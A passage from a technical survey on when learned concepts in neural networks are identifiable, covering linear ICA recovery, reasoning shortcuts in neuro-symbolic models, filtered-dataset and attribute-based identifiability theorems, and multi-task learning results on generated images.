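The theorem is a problem for the factor definition in particular, because that definition's main appeal was a set of concepts fixed before anyone asks a question. The process that made the images may well fix the factors, but they cannot be identified from the images alone, so somebody has to supply further information.

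### Information that removes the ambiguity

The simplest remedy is to label a few images. If someone records the size of the object in some of the images, an analyst can look for the direction in the (u₁, u₂) plane along which the recorded size grows, which is z₁. Pairs of images can also reveal this direction, without any measurement. If two images differ only in size, their codes differ along the size axis, and both u₁ and u₂ change in the rotated code, which shows that it mixes the factors.

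Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, take the harder case in which there are no labels or pairs, only a network that someone has already trained. The network turns an image into a vector e, and they assume that

e = Dz,

where D is an invertible matrix. The network has thus undone the complicated process behind the pixels and left only a linear mixture of the factors. A method for discovering concepts returns a matrix M whose rows are directions, much like concept activation vectors. It succeeds if Me equals z up to the order and scale of the entries.

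In this setting, two classical methods provably recover the factors under certain conditions. Principal component analysis searches for perpendicular directions along which the values are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie in perpendicular directions in the network. Independent component analysis searches for directions along which the values are statistically independent. It recovers the factors for any invertible D if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

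Gaussian factors are the exception because their points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so a search for independence cannot single out the original axes. By contrast, points with two uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the rotated coordinate u₁ can be extreme only if the other, u₂, is close to zero. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, so the search returns to the original axes.

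This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which also covers uniform factors, because Leemann and colleagues assume a linear relationship, e = Dz. For uniform factors, the theorem's alternative code bends the square into itself, which no linear map can do.

The independence assumption is more likely to fail in practice. Leemann and colleagues' main example is an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training pictures had dark backgrounds. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated in those pictures, so neither classical guarantee applies. The researchers therefore look at how the factors change the pixels. Their stricter condition, disjoint mechanisms, requires small changes in different factors to affect different pixels, as when one factor controls a bird's wings and another its head. The looser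 condition, independent mechanisms, requires the pixel changes to be orthogonal, meaning that the products of the changes at each pixel sum to zero.

A white square on a black background shows the difference. Moving it to the right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens pixels along its left edge, while enlarging it brightens both edges. The two changes affect some of the same pixels, so the mechanisms are not disjoint, but the products of the changes sum to zero, so the looser condition holds. Under either condition, the factors may be Gaussian or depend on one another in any way. Both conditions also require the assumption that the network does not respond to pixel changes that the factors could not have caused. In experiments that included dependent factors, the new methods matched the true factors up to 29% better than competing methods.

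All these theorems define concepts as the generative factors of the data. An analyst can check whether the directions found are independent and non-Gaussian, but cannot confirm e = Dz without knowing z. D may also not be invertible if the network was trained for a single task. For example, a network that only has to find hearts on the left may discard vertical position. No method could then recover vertical position from the network, but an explanation of its answers would not need it.

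### Task labels leave the concepts open

Most datasets come with labels for some task, but these labels are often not enough to recover the concepts. Suppose each image shows two digits, c₁ and c₂, each 0 or 1, and the label is y = c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. A model is given this rule and has to learn to read the digits from only the images and y.

| Digits in the image | Correct label | Digits with both flipped | Label from flipped digits |
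|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 can still get every label right. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a model reaches the correct labels through concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. The term comes from neuro-symbolic AI, in which a network reads concepts and logical rules compute the answer from them.

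Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a model 20 times on handwritten digits. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 swapped the digits, about the number expected by chance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the same pattern for XOR on four digits, where every model tested had high accuracy on the labels but 50% on the concepts.

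Van Krieken and colleagues show that the usual design prevents a model from reporting ambiguity it cannot resolve. Most such models give each digit its own probability, independently of the others. To express uncertainty between "0, 1" and "1, 0", the model would have to assign 0.5 to each value of each digit. All four combinations would then have probability 0.25, so the correct label would get a probability of only 0.5, when it should be certain. A network that assigns probabilities to whole pairs does not have this problem. With a suitable training objective, it learned to put 0.5 on each of the two valid pairs.

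Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) that if M combinations of concept values lead to the same label, a model can read each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. XOR has two combinations for each label, so there are 2² · 2² = 16 ways to get every label right. Only one of these reads the digits correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If one network reads each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to flip both digits, reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. According to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), XOR on three digits has 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions when the network reads all the digits together, but only the correct one when it reads them separately, because flipping all three digits changes the label.

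The same count applies to the question "Is there a heart on the left?" with the two concepts "heart" and "left". One combination of concepts gives yes and three give no, so there are 1 · 3³ = 27 ways to get every label right, and 26 of them are wrong about the concepts. One of these 26 swaps the two concepts, so the model predicts "heart" for everything on the left and "left" for every heart. Shown a square on the left, it correctly answers no, but its explanation is that the image contains a heart that is not on the left.

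When there are no shortcuts at all, labels can be enough. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove a theorem for models that learn the rule as well as the concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does. It rests on three assumptions:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
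- Spreading probability over concept combinations with different labels never makes a label more likely than committing to one combination.

The theorem concerns deterministic shortcuts, which always map the same combination of true concept values to the same predicted values. If a task has no such shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule, except that the concepts may be reordered and their values renamed.

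A model has many more shortcuts available when it must learn the rule. For the task of telling whether the sum of two digits between 0 and 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it. In their experiments, they used the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model reports a concept wrongly or misses one. When the task was to add two digits, which has no shortcuts, a bottleneck model without concept labels scored 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. When the task was to say whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 on the answers and 0.09 on the digits. On that same task, DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that was given the correct rule, scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.43 on the digits. Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd, and the models tended to merge odd digits with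 each other and even digits with each other.

Such a model can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. One shortcut codes each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracts the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but −1 for the missing kind. The model scored 0.01 on the missing pairs. Concept labels for every training image raised the score only to 0.40, because identifying the digits correctly does not determine the rule for pairs that never occur in training. Adding direct training on the correct rule raised it to 0.97.

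Two easier remedies, training the model to rebuild its input and training it to spread its concepts evenly, did not make the concepts more accurate. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered versions of an image alike, kept the model from merging digits but did not make it name them correctly. A few labels may help more. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit is enough to settle which concept goes with which digit, because it fixes what each concept looks like. Training on several tasks that share concepts can also rule out shortcuts that any one of the tasks would allow.

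#### What a shortcut costs

The flipped digits predict XOR as well as the true ones, so a defender of the task definition could reply that they are not wrong and only seem so because someone attached names to them. This is partly right. Marconato and colleagues agree that shortcuts do no harm if accurate, rule-abiding predictions are the only goal, but shortcuts can cause harm when the network is reused for another task. Their example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights and has learned to classify both as red lights. If the same network were used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

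The reply also means that, when each image determines the answer to a yes/no question, the only concept the labels are guaranteed to identify is a copy of the label. Finer concepts, such as the separate reasons "heart" and "left", need support from outside the task unless the rule happens to exclude every shortcut.

Given the rule and a list of the concept combinations that occur, one can check before training whether a task is free of shortcuts. This makes the central condition of these theorems easier to test than most in this field, but the check is still computationally hard in general. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that it is coNP-complete, which means that no fast method is likely to work in every case. They also prove that counting the shortcuts or finding the smallest repair is hard. As a quick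 first test, they show that a task has a shortcut if swapping two concept values turns one valid reading into another. Their counterexample shows that a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a flaw in a related framework by the same three researchers, which studied shortcuts as symmetries of the rules. That framework relabels the values of all concepts in the same way, although a colour and a shape do not have the same values. Padding the lists of values to equal length produces false alarms. On one benchmark, it left 90.91% of pairs of solutions unexplained, and giving each concept its own relabelling reduced this to zero. All 94 shortcuts that Xu observed in training occurred where the corrected theory had predicted a risk, and none occurred in the 48 places it had classified as safe. The other assumptions are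 harder to verify. The first, that the image determines the concepts, fails when a parked van hides a pedestrian.

### Recovering only the concepts of interest

The results so far try to recover either all the factors or all the concepts in a rule. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, take a position in between. They write the data as X = f(Z), where Z is a point in a space of d dimensions, and do not claim that Z is the true process behind the data. All they require is that the concepts of interest are linear in Z. A concept is a linear map A, and an input has the concept with value b if

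AZ = b, where Z = f⁻¹(X).

The points that satisfy this equation form an affine subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. The simplest concepts, called atoms, have a single row a and a single number b as their value. Redness could be an atom, with b as its intensity. "Small and dark red" combines two atoms, so its value is a list of two numbers.

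The definition treats both sets of coordinates in the rotation example alike. Size is the atom a = (1, 0), and the blend of size and brightness, u₂, is the atom a = (1, 1)/√2. What decides between them is the choice of data. The analyst starts with a general dataset and adds others that someone has filtered for particular concepts at particular values, for example images of dark red objects. Filtering is imprecise, so the density of a filtered dataset is

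p_C(Z) ∝ p(Z) · Πₖ q((AZ − b)ₖ),

where p is the density of the general dataset and q is the density of the error. An image is more likely to pass the filter the closer its value is to b. Filtering for size would recover size, and filtering for the blend would recover the blend.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose there are n atoms in all, each filtered dataset uses some of them, and every atom appears at least once. The theorem assumes the following:

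- The function f is differentiable and never maps two different points to the same input.
- The n atoms are linearly independent directions.
- The error in filtering is Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed variance σ².
- The filtered datasets are diverse. Let M be the table with one row per filtered dataset and one column per atom, with the entry 1/σ² if the dataset filters on that atom and 0 otherwise. Let B have the same layout, with b/σ² in place of 1/σ². Then M must have rank n, and some combination of rows must cancel every column of M but no column of B.
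- For any two atoms, some dataset filters on the first and not on the second.

Under these conditions, the data determine the value of every atom for every input, up to the order of the atoms, a scale and a shift. The analyst doesn't have to know which atoms each dataset was filtered on.

The case of one atom shows how this works. Let t = a · Z be the redness of an image, and let two datasets be filtered at b₁ and b₂. Compare each with the general dataset by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. The unknown p cancels, which leaves

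r₁ = −(t − b₁)²/2σ² + constant, r₂ = −(t − b₂)²/2σ² + constant.

From r₁ alone one can tell how far t is from b₁ but not on which side. Subtracting removes the squares:

r₁ − r₂ = (b₁ − b₂) · t/σ² + constant.

This is redness, up to scale and shift, provided that b₁ and b₂ differ. Recovering one atom therefore requires three datasets, the general one and two filtered ones.

With n atoms, M can have rank n only if there are at least n filtered datasets. One more is needed to cancel the squares, and the general dataset brings the total to n + 2. Rajendran and colleagues prove that this number is typically enough if the filter values vary freely. The total does not depend on the dimension d, because the directions that nobody filters on drop out of the ratios along with p. Methods that recover everything generally need about as many datasets as there are dimensions. For five concepts in a space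 of 1,000 dimensions, they would need roughly 1,000 datasets instead of 7.

Training a classifier to tell each filtered dataset from the general one gives an estimate of the ratios. On synthetic data with up to four concepts in eight dimensions, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also used the idea to steer the language model LLaMA towards true answers. This raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing technique. They assumed that the model already represented truth linearly, so this result does not test the theorem.

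This theorem is closest to the vocabulary definition, since its concepts are whatever a person can filter for. It suits graded properties better than a yes/no concept such as "heart on the left". An analyst who does the filtering can choose datasets that meet the diversity conditions. The theorem assumes Gaussian error for convenience, and nothing suggests that photographs tagged "red" follow it, but one can test the assumption. With one atom, r₁ should be a quadratic function of r₁ − r₂. Linearity in some space is harder to establish, and for this the researchers rely on others' findings that many trained networks encode concepts as directions.

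### Concepts tied to classes, causal variables and attributes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the linearity requirement and use class labels instead of filtered datasets. They divide the variables behind an image into those that depend on its class and those, such as lighting, that do not. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Their first theorem compares two classes at a time and shows that the concepts sharks have and turtles lack can be separated from all the concepts of turtles, and vice versa.

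Comparing only these two classes doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because both belong to sharks alone. Separating them requires another class that has only one of the two. A second theorem shows that if the classes are diverse enough, every class-dependent concept can be recovered individually, up to order and an invertible change of scale. If the classes are diverse enough only for some concepts, the guarantee still holds for those concepts, whereas many earlier theorems gave no guarantee once a condition failed anywhere.

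Here the concepts are generative factors. The task doesn't change what these factors are, but it affects which of them can be learned, because a different set of classes for the same images would make different ones recoverable. Some of the proof's assumptions would be hard to check. The learned model must have no more links between classes and concepts than the true model, but nobody knows how many links the true model has. The concepts must also be independent within each class, which fails for a bird species whose males are both larger and brighter than its females. The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, although real class labels don't vary smoothly.

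#### Concepts made from groups of variables

Fokkema and colleagues assume that another method has already recovered the causal variables up to order and a separate transformation of each. These variables are generative factors that may influence one another. Their method matches the recovered variables with concepts that people have labelled. Each concept is a transformation of one variable in the basic version and of a group of variables in the extended version. The method predicts each labelled concept from all the variables, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant variables to zero, and then picks the variable or group with the largest weights.

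The theorem says how many labels this takes. With one weight per variable, the bound on the error is proportional to

(σ/√N) · √(1 + √(8L) + 8L), where L = log(d/δ).

N is the number of labelled examples, d the number of variables, σ the noise in the labels and δ the accepted risk of failure. The method picks the right variable once the true weight is more than twice the bound. The bound depends on d only through a logarithm, so going from 10 variables to 1,000 at a risk of 5% requires about 1.8 times as many labels for the same bound.

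The correlation between any two recovered variables must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. This assumption is easy to check but will often fail. For example, Leemann and colleagues mention that wing and head colour in birds often depend on each other. The data cannot confirm the assumption that the first method recovered the causal variables correctly, but Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels even when the recovery was imperfect.

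This result comes closest of those here to combining the definitions, since concepts are built from factors and people's labels define the concepts. A concept can combine several factors, but the matching assigns each concept a separate group of factors, so one list cannot include both "heart on the left" and "heart in the top half", because both use shape.

#### Concepts indexed by attributes

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, bring many earlier theorems into one framework. An attribute a is any recorded condition under which an observation arose, such as an experimental treatment. It shifts the distribution of the concepts c, and the concepts produce the observation. In their running example,

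p(c | a) ∝ q(c) · exp(f(a) · c), X = g(c),

with f and g unknown. They compare each attribute with a reference attribute a₀ through the logarithm of the ratio of densities. As with the filtered datasets, the unknown part q cancels, and what is left is (f(a) − f(a₀)) · c plus a constant. If the vectors f(a) − f(a₀) span all the dimensions of c, the data determine c up to an invertible affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift.

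That result doesn't rule out rotations, which are affine maps, so it would leave the original ambiguity in place for the images that vary in size and brightness. Recovering each concept individually requires further assumptions, for instance that the concepts are independent given each attribute and vary enough between attributes.

If the vectors span fewer dimensions, the data determine only the part of c that lies within the span. Suppose the only attribute recorded for a set of medical scans is the patient's age, and age shifts the concepts along a single line. Then only the position along that line can be recovered. The concepts are still generative factors, but which part of them can be recovered depends on which attributes someone chose to record. An analyst can estimate how many dimensions the attributes cover by counting the linearly independent log-ratios, but because c is unobserved,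 this count doesn't show whether they cover all the dimensions of c.

Yi and colleagues also ask when two models that agree on the observed attributes must agree on new ones. Without restrictions on f, they never have to, because one can change f at an unseen attribute without changing anything else. Suppose instead that an experimenter can apply any subset of ten treatments, and that treatments affect the concept distribution only singly and in pairs. Of the 1,024 subsets, 56 contain at most two treatments. Two models that make the same predictions for those 56 must also do so for all 1,024, even if neither has identified the individual concepts. An experimenter can look for violations of the pairwise assumption by applying three treatments together and comparing the outcome with the prediction.

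## Proofs and simulations on networks trained for many tasks

When a network is trained to answer a single yes/no question about each image, the labels guarantee only a concept that matches the answer. A network trained to answer many questions about the same image is more constrained, because it has to use one internal code for all of them. If the questions differ enough, that code can come to contain the generative factors, even though nobody labelled them. The task definition and the factor definition would then give much the same concepts.

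### From confidence to position

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a result of this kind. Let z be a list of m factors. At each of t steps, normal noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every factor independently, and an unknown function turns the noisy values into something like pixels, which the network receives. The function has to be one-to-one, so that it loses no information. The network answers n yes/no questions at once, and the correct answer to question i is yes if

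wᵢ · z > bᵢ.

With two factors, this means z lies on one side of a straight line. The normal wᵢ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the line, and bᵢ sets the line's distance from the origin. One question might be whether an object is large, and another whether 0.6 times its size plus 0.8 times its brightness exceeds some threshold.

The theorem is about an ideal network, in which every output equals the true probability of yes given the inputs so far. If σ is above zero and the normals span all m dimensions (which takes at least m questions), the network's internal state must contain ẑ. This is the average of the noisy factor values and the best estimate of z that the inputs allow.

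The proof starts with a single question. If no value of z is more likely than another in advance, the inputs leave a normal distribution over z, centred on ẑ, with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction. Only the direction across the boundary affects the answer, so the probability of yes is

pᵢ = Φ(kᵢ√t/σ), where kᵢ = wᵢ · ẑ − bᵢ.

Here Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a, and kᵢ is the signed distance from ẑ to the boundary. An output near 0.5 means that the estimate is close to the boundary, and an output near 1 means that it is far over on the yes side. Because Φ always increases, one can reverse it and compute the distance from the output:

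kᵢ = (σ/√t) · Φ⁻¹(pᵢ).

Each output therefore gives one linear equation, wᵢ · ẑ = kᵢ + bᵢ, and m independent equations have exactly one solution. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to working out a position from its distances to several cell towers.

Suppose there are two factors, noise with σ = 1, a single observation, and two boundaries through the origin with normals (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the network outputs 0.579 and 0.516. Inverting Φ gives distances of 0.20 and 0.04 from the boundaries. The first distance gives ẑ₁ = 0.20. The second gives 0.6 · 0.20 + 0.8 · ẑ₂ = 0.04, so ẑ₂ = −0.10 and the estimate is (0.2, −0.1). Neither output depends on the second factor alone, but the two together determine its estimate. With only the first output, ẑ₁ would still be 0.2, but ẑ₂ could have any value.

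Without noise, an ideal network in this example would be certain, and both outputs would be 1 for the point (0.2, −0.1) and for the point (5, 3). The outputs would then show only which side of each line a point is on.

Networks usually compute a score for each question and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, whose curve closely resembles Φ. Vafidis and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by 0.5886 · σ/√t gives the approximate distances. In the example, the scores 0.319 and 0.064 give the point (0.19, −0.09), close to the exact answer. The scores are weighted sums of the activations in the last layer, so weighted sums of those activations are enough to read out the factors.

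The proof uses only the network's outputs, so it applies to any architecture that outputs the correct probabilities, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers are organised. Some of its assumptions can be relaxed. The noise can follow other distributions, as long as distances can be computed from the probabilities. If the network is imperfect but its errors are independent and average zero, the error in ẑ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions.

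The assumption about the order of the noise and the scrambling is harder to relax. Camera noise arises after the scene has become a picture, and it can make two different scenes look identical. Vafidis and colleagues compare the picture to a crumpled sheet of paper, where a small move off the surface can reach a part that would be far away if the sheet were flat.

### Simulations with two to five factors

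To test the theorem, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each new input. Each network had 64 units and received 20 noisy observations of two factors, scrambled by a fixed random network. The factors lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise had σ = 0.2. After training, the researchers froze the network and fitted a linear readout of the factors on three quadrants of the factor plane. On the held-out fourth quadrant, the readout explained a median of 96% of the variance (r² = 0.96), compared with 97% for a readout fitted on all four quadrants. Averaging the 20 unscrambled observations would give an r² of 0.976, so the networks had little room to improve.

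With more factors, the readouts did badly when there were fewer questions than factors and improved once there were at least as many. In recurrent networks with many factors, the improvement was gradual. Small GPT-2-type transformers, with one layer and eight attention heads, did almost perfectly as soon as there were as many questions as factors.

The theorem also predicts that readout directions for different factors will be at right angles when there are many random boundaries. In the worked example, which has only two boundaries, the directions meet at about 121 degrees. The directions approached right angles in the recurrent networks when there were many more questions than factors, and in the transformers starting from the minimum number of questions.

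More noise in training made the factors easier to read out, even though it lowered accuracy on the questions to just over 90%. With enough noise, three questions worked as well as twelve did with less noise. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form a two-dimensional map of the factors.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, obtained similar codes without noise in feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass. They scrambled five factors into a code of nearly 200 dimensions, in which each input activated about 4% of the units, and then trained networks on random yes/no questions with straight boundaries. To test the code the networks learned, they fitted a classifier for a new question on one half of the factor space and applied it to the other half. They did the same with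 a regression that predicted a factor's value.

After training on a single question, the code collapsed onto a line that held little information besides the answer. The new classifiers were more than 90% correct in the unseen half once the network had trained on 8 questions, and the regressions passed r² = 0.8 at 9. When each question applied to only part of the factor space, both reached these thresholds at 14 questions. When each training example came with the answer to only one question, the classifiers reached theirs at 11 and the regressions at 14. These numbers are above the theoretical minimum of five but far below the number of possible combinations of factor values.

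Johnston and Fusi use a simplified version of the network to explain why this happens without noise. Questions with straight boundaries have correlated answers, and training strengthens a component of the code with about as many dimensions as there are factors or questions, whichever is fewer. When there are many questions and few factors, one shared map of the factors helps answer all the questions.

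They also used images from dSprites and a set of rendered chairs, which they first passed through a network trained to recognise objects. Neither the pixels nor that network's code did well on the two tests. After training on questions about position and scale for dSprites, and position and rotation for the chairs, the new classifiers worked well in the unseen half and the regressions moderately well.

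### How the form of the labels shapes the code

Reading out a factor from one set of examples is weaker evidence than it may seem. A linear classifier could already answer random questions accurately from Johnston and Fusi's scrambled input if its training examples covered the whole factor space. It failed only when it was trained on one half of the space and tested on the other.

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, illustrate the difference with handwritten digits that are odd or even and small or large. A network could place the four combinations at the corners of a square, so that the step from odd to even is the same for small and large digits. Or it could give each combination its own axis, which puts them at the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear classifier can separate odd from even in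 both arrangements, but in the tetrahedron the step from odd to even for small digits is at right angles to the step for large ones. The parallelism score, the cosine of the angle between the two steps, is 1 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron.

Wang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer has a score of 1 whenever training reaches the best possible solution. The proof assumes the usual penalty on large weights, yes/no factors, and equally many examples of each combination of factors. It also assumes that the labels are the factors themselves, so the theorem explains why a network arranges known factors neatly but doesn't help find factors that nobody has labelled.

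Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how the score changes during training with two yes/no factors, shape and colour. They split the differences among the four combinations into a part for shape, a part for colour and an interaction part, which separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let ν be the strength of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, with νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the labels. In a network without non-linear units, the score for shape ends at

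α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Suppose the four combinations look equally different from each other, so that νₓ = 1. If the network has one yes/no label for shape and one for colour, the labels have no interaction part, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. If it instead has a separate output for each combination, all three parts are equally strong, ν_y is 1 and α is 0. Both sets of labels carry the same information, but only the first gives shape a single direction in the code. The form of the labels affects how the network represents a factor, even when the factor and the images stay the same.

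Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, depend more on the inputs. Yang and colleagues find, under some symmetry assumptions, that even when the labels have no interaction part, α reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1, and it approaches −1 as νₓ grows. They also trained a convolutional network on shape and colour in Shapes3D. Its score did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

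Applying a readout to new contexts is risky when the score is imperfect. Suppose an analyst fits a readout for shape on red objects and uses it on blue ones. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, an error rate of 2.3% at α = 1 would rise to about 25% at α = 1/3. They also prove that common non-linear units generally make the signals passing through them less parallel. In the language model Gemma 4, bypassing one set of such units made the directions more parallel for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested and raised readout accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

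### Directions without axes

The multi-task theorem recovers the position of ẑ but does not determine which axes to describe it with. In the earlier example of images that vary in size and brightness, a boundary that is straight in those two factors is also straight in their rotated blends, u₁ and u₂, and rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. Every condition of the theorem therefore holds for the blends if it holds for the factors. A linear readout finds size because it was fitted to the true sizes, and it would find u₂ just as easily if fitted to values of u₂. Requiring the directions to be at right angles doesn't settle the choice of axes, since a rotation preserves angles.

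Johnston and Fusi deliberately accept mixed codes, as do Vafidis and colleagues, who call a code "disentangled" if the directions for different factors are at right angles, even when every unit responds to several factors. The usual definition, which concerns single coordinates, is stricter.

More knowledge about the tasks could determine the axes. According to Vafidis and colleagues, Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2023 that training on many tasks produces disentangled codes if each task depends on few factors and training also pushes the readouts to be sparse. In the rotation example, the question "Is the object large?" needs one coordinate if the code stores size and brightness, and two if it stores the blends, so a preference for few coordinates favours size and brightness. If most of the questions were about the blends, the same preference would favour the blends, so what counts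 as a factor would depend on the tasks.

In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) measured individual coordinates in networks trained without such a preference. They used dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which all have known factors. For each dataset, they made ten tasks by feeding the true factors into ten random networks and using each network's output as the number to predict. The multi-task network had one encoder shared by all ten tasks and a separate output network for each.

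For one of their measures, they hold a factor fixed, find the coordinate that varies least, and check how often that coordinate identifies the factor. The multi-task networks scored 0.50, 0.59 and 0.36 on the three datasets, while networks trained on a single task averaged 0.31, 0.27 and 0.21. The multi-task code also kept much more of the image. A decoder trained to rebuild dSprites images from it had an error of 36, compared with 326 for a single-task code and 308 for an untrained network.

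But the multi-task networks scored only 0.08, 0.14 and 0.10 on completeness, which would be 1 if all the information about each factor were in a single coordinate. They scored higher than the single-task networks, but the information about each factor was still spread over many coordinates. This is expected if training on many tasks determines at most directions, although the theorem does not cover these tasks, because they are strongly non-linear in the factors.

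Maziarka and colleagues then asked whether, conversely, a disentangled code makes many tasks easier to learn. They trained the task networks on the true factors and on codes from three kinds of autoencoder, including FactorVAE, a variant of the VAE that pushes its coordinates towards independence. The table shows the errors.

| Input to the task networks | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
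| True factors | 150.2 | 73.0 | 108.6 |
| Plain autoencoder | 80.1 | 114.9 | 150.2 |
| VAE | 63.3 | 132.1 | 194.9 |
| FactorVAE | 91.9 | 118.4 | 151.6 |

The true factors gave the best results on two datasets and by far the worst on dSprites. FactorVAE produced more disentangled codes than the plain autoencoder by most measures, but had slightly higher errors on all three datasets. The main argument for fixed factors was that they can be reused across tasks, and in this experiment that advantage was inconsistent.

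### Missing factors, correlations and curved boundaries

If none of the questions depends on an object's rotation, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network represents rotation. Johnston and Fusi predict that when the tasks use only three of five factors, those three will get consistent directions, while the other two will remain in the activity in a tangled form. Vafidis and colleagues add that richer sets of tasks can reveal finer factors. The factors that get consistent directions are therefore relative to the whole set of tasks, even if they don't depend on any one task. The network also has to work on the questions together. When a cue indicated which of two questions a recurrent network should answer, the network developed a separate code for each, and the two factors could not be read out.

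Correlated factors cause less trouble for networks trained on many tasks than for methods that search for independent directions. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on 24 questions about two correlated factors, then tested the readout on inputs spread evenly over the whole plane. Performance hardly fell until the correlation passed 0.97, and it dropped sharply when the correlation was perfect. Fokkema and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, requires correlations close to zero. Training on questions about each factor helps a network separate factors that rarely vary independently in the inputs, as long as they do so in a few training examples.

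The theorem approximately covers gently curved boundaries, because a short stretch of such a curve is almost straight. It does not cover others, such as the boundary where z₁ · z₂ equals a threshold. Whether the product exceeds the threshold doesn't change if the two factors swap values, so questions of this kind alone are not enough to tell which factor is which. When Vafidis and colleagues alternated them with straight-boundary questions during training, the readout still reached a median r² of 0.94 in the unseen quadrant.

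Johnston and Fusi tried a more extreme case, in which they divided the factor space into a grid and assigned yes or no to each cell at random. The XOR question about two digits has the same form on a two-by-two grid. Networks trained only on such grid questions did not recover the factors. Networks trained on 15 questions with straight boundaries did, and adding more than 45 grid questions weakened the result only moderately. Networks can therefore recover the factors when only a minority of the questions have straight boundaries, but not when none do.

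### Readable factors and the reasons for an answer

In the worked example, the second output depends only on 0.6 · ẑ₁ + 0.8 · ẑ₂, which is 0.04. The point (−0.2, 0.2) gives the same sum, so it gives the same output, 0.516. This weighted sum is a task-relative concept, built for one question. The factors can also explain the answer, since the first adds 0.12 to the sum and the second subtracts 0.08. Someone who understands size and brightness may prefer that explanation to one that uses an unnamed blend, but because of their vocabulary and not because of the theorem.

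The first output depends only on ẑ₁. An analyst could read out the second factor from the same internal state equally well, but it would be wrong to cite that factor as a reason for the first output. A successful readout is weak evidence that a factor matters for an output, because the theorem predicts that every factor will be readable in a network trained on enough tasks, including factors that the output does not depend on.

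Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation. Their theory assumes that the world divides into separate factors, but not every problem does, or should. A coarser description that leaves some factors merged might suit many problems better, and they suggest that the tasks might reflect this.

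## Controlled comparisons on generated images

Because researchers know the factors of dSprites and Shapes3D exactly, they can ask different questions about the same images and check which factors a trained model captures each time. Two early studies did this with small networks and 64 × 64 pixel images. One compared several ways of obtaining concepts, and the other introduced GlanceNets, the model proposed alongside the definition of concepts as generative factors.

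### Labels, tasks and pixels

Kazhdan and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2021. They tested three methods:

- A concept bottleneck model learned its concepts from labelled images.
- A weakly supervised VAE learned from pairs of images that differed in only a few factors, and a separate classifier then read the factor values from its code.
- Concept extraction started with a network already trained on a task, and a separate classifier learned to read the concepts from the network's hidden layers.

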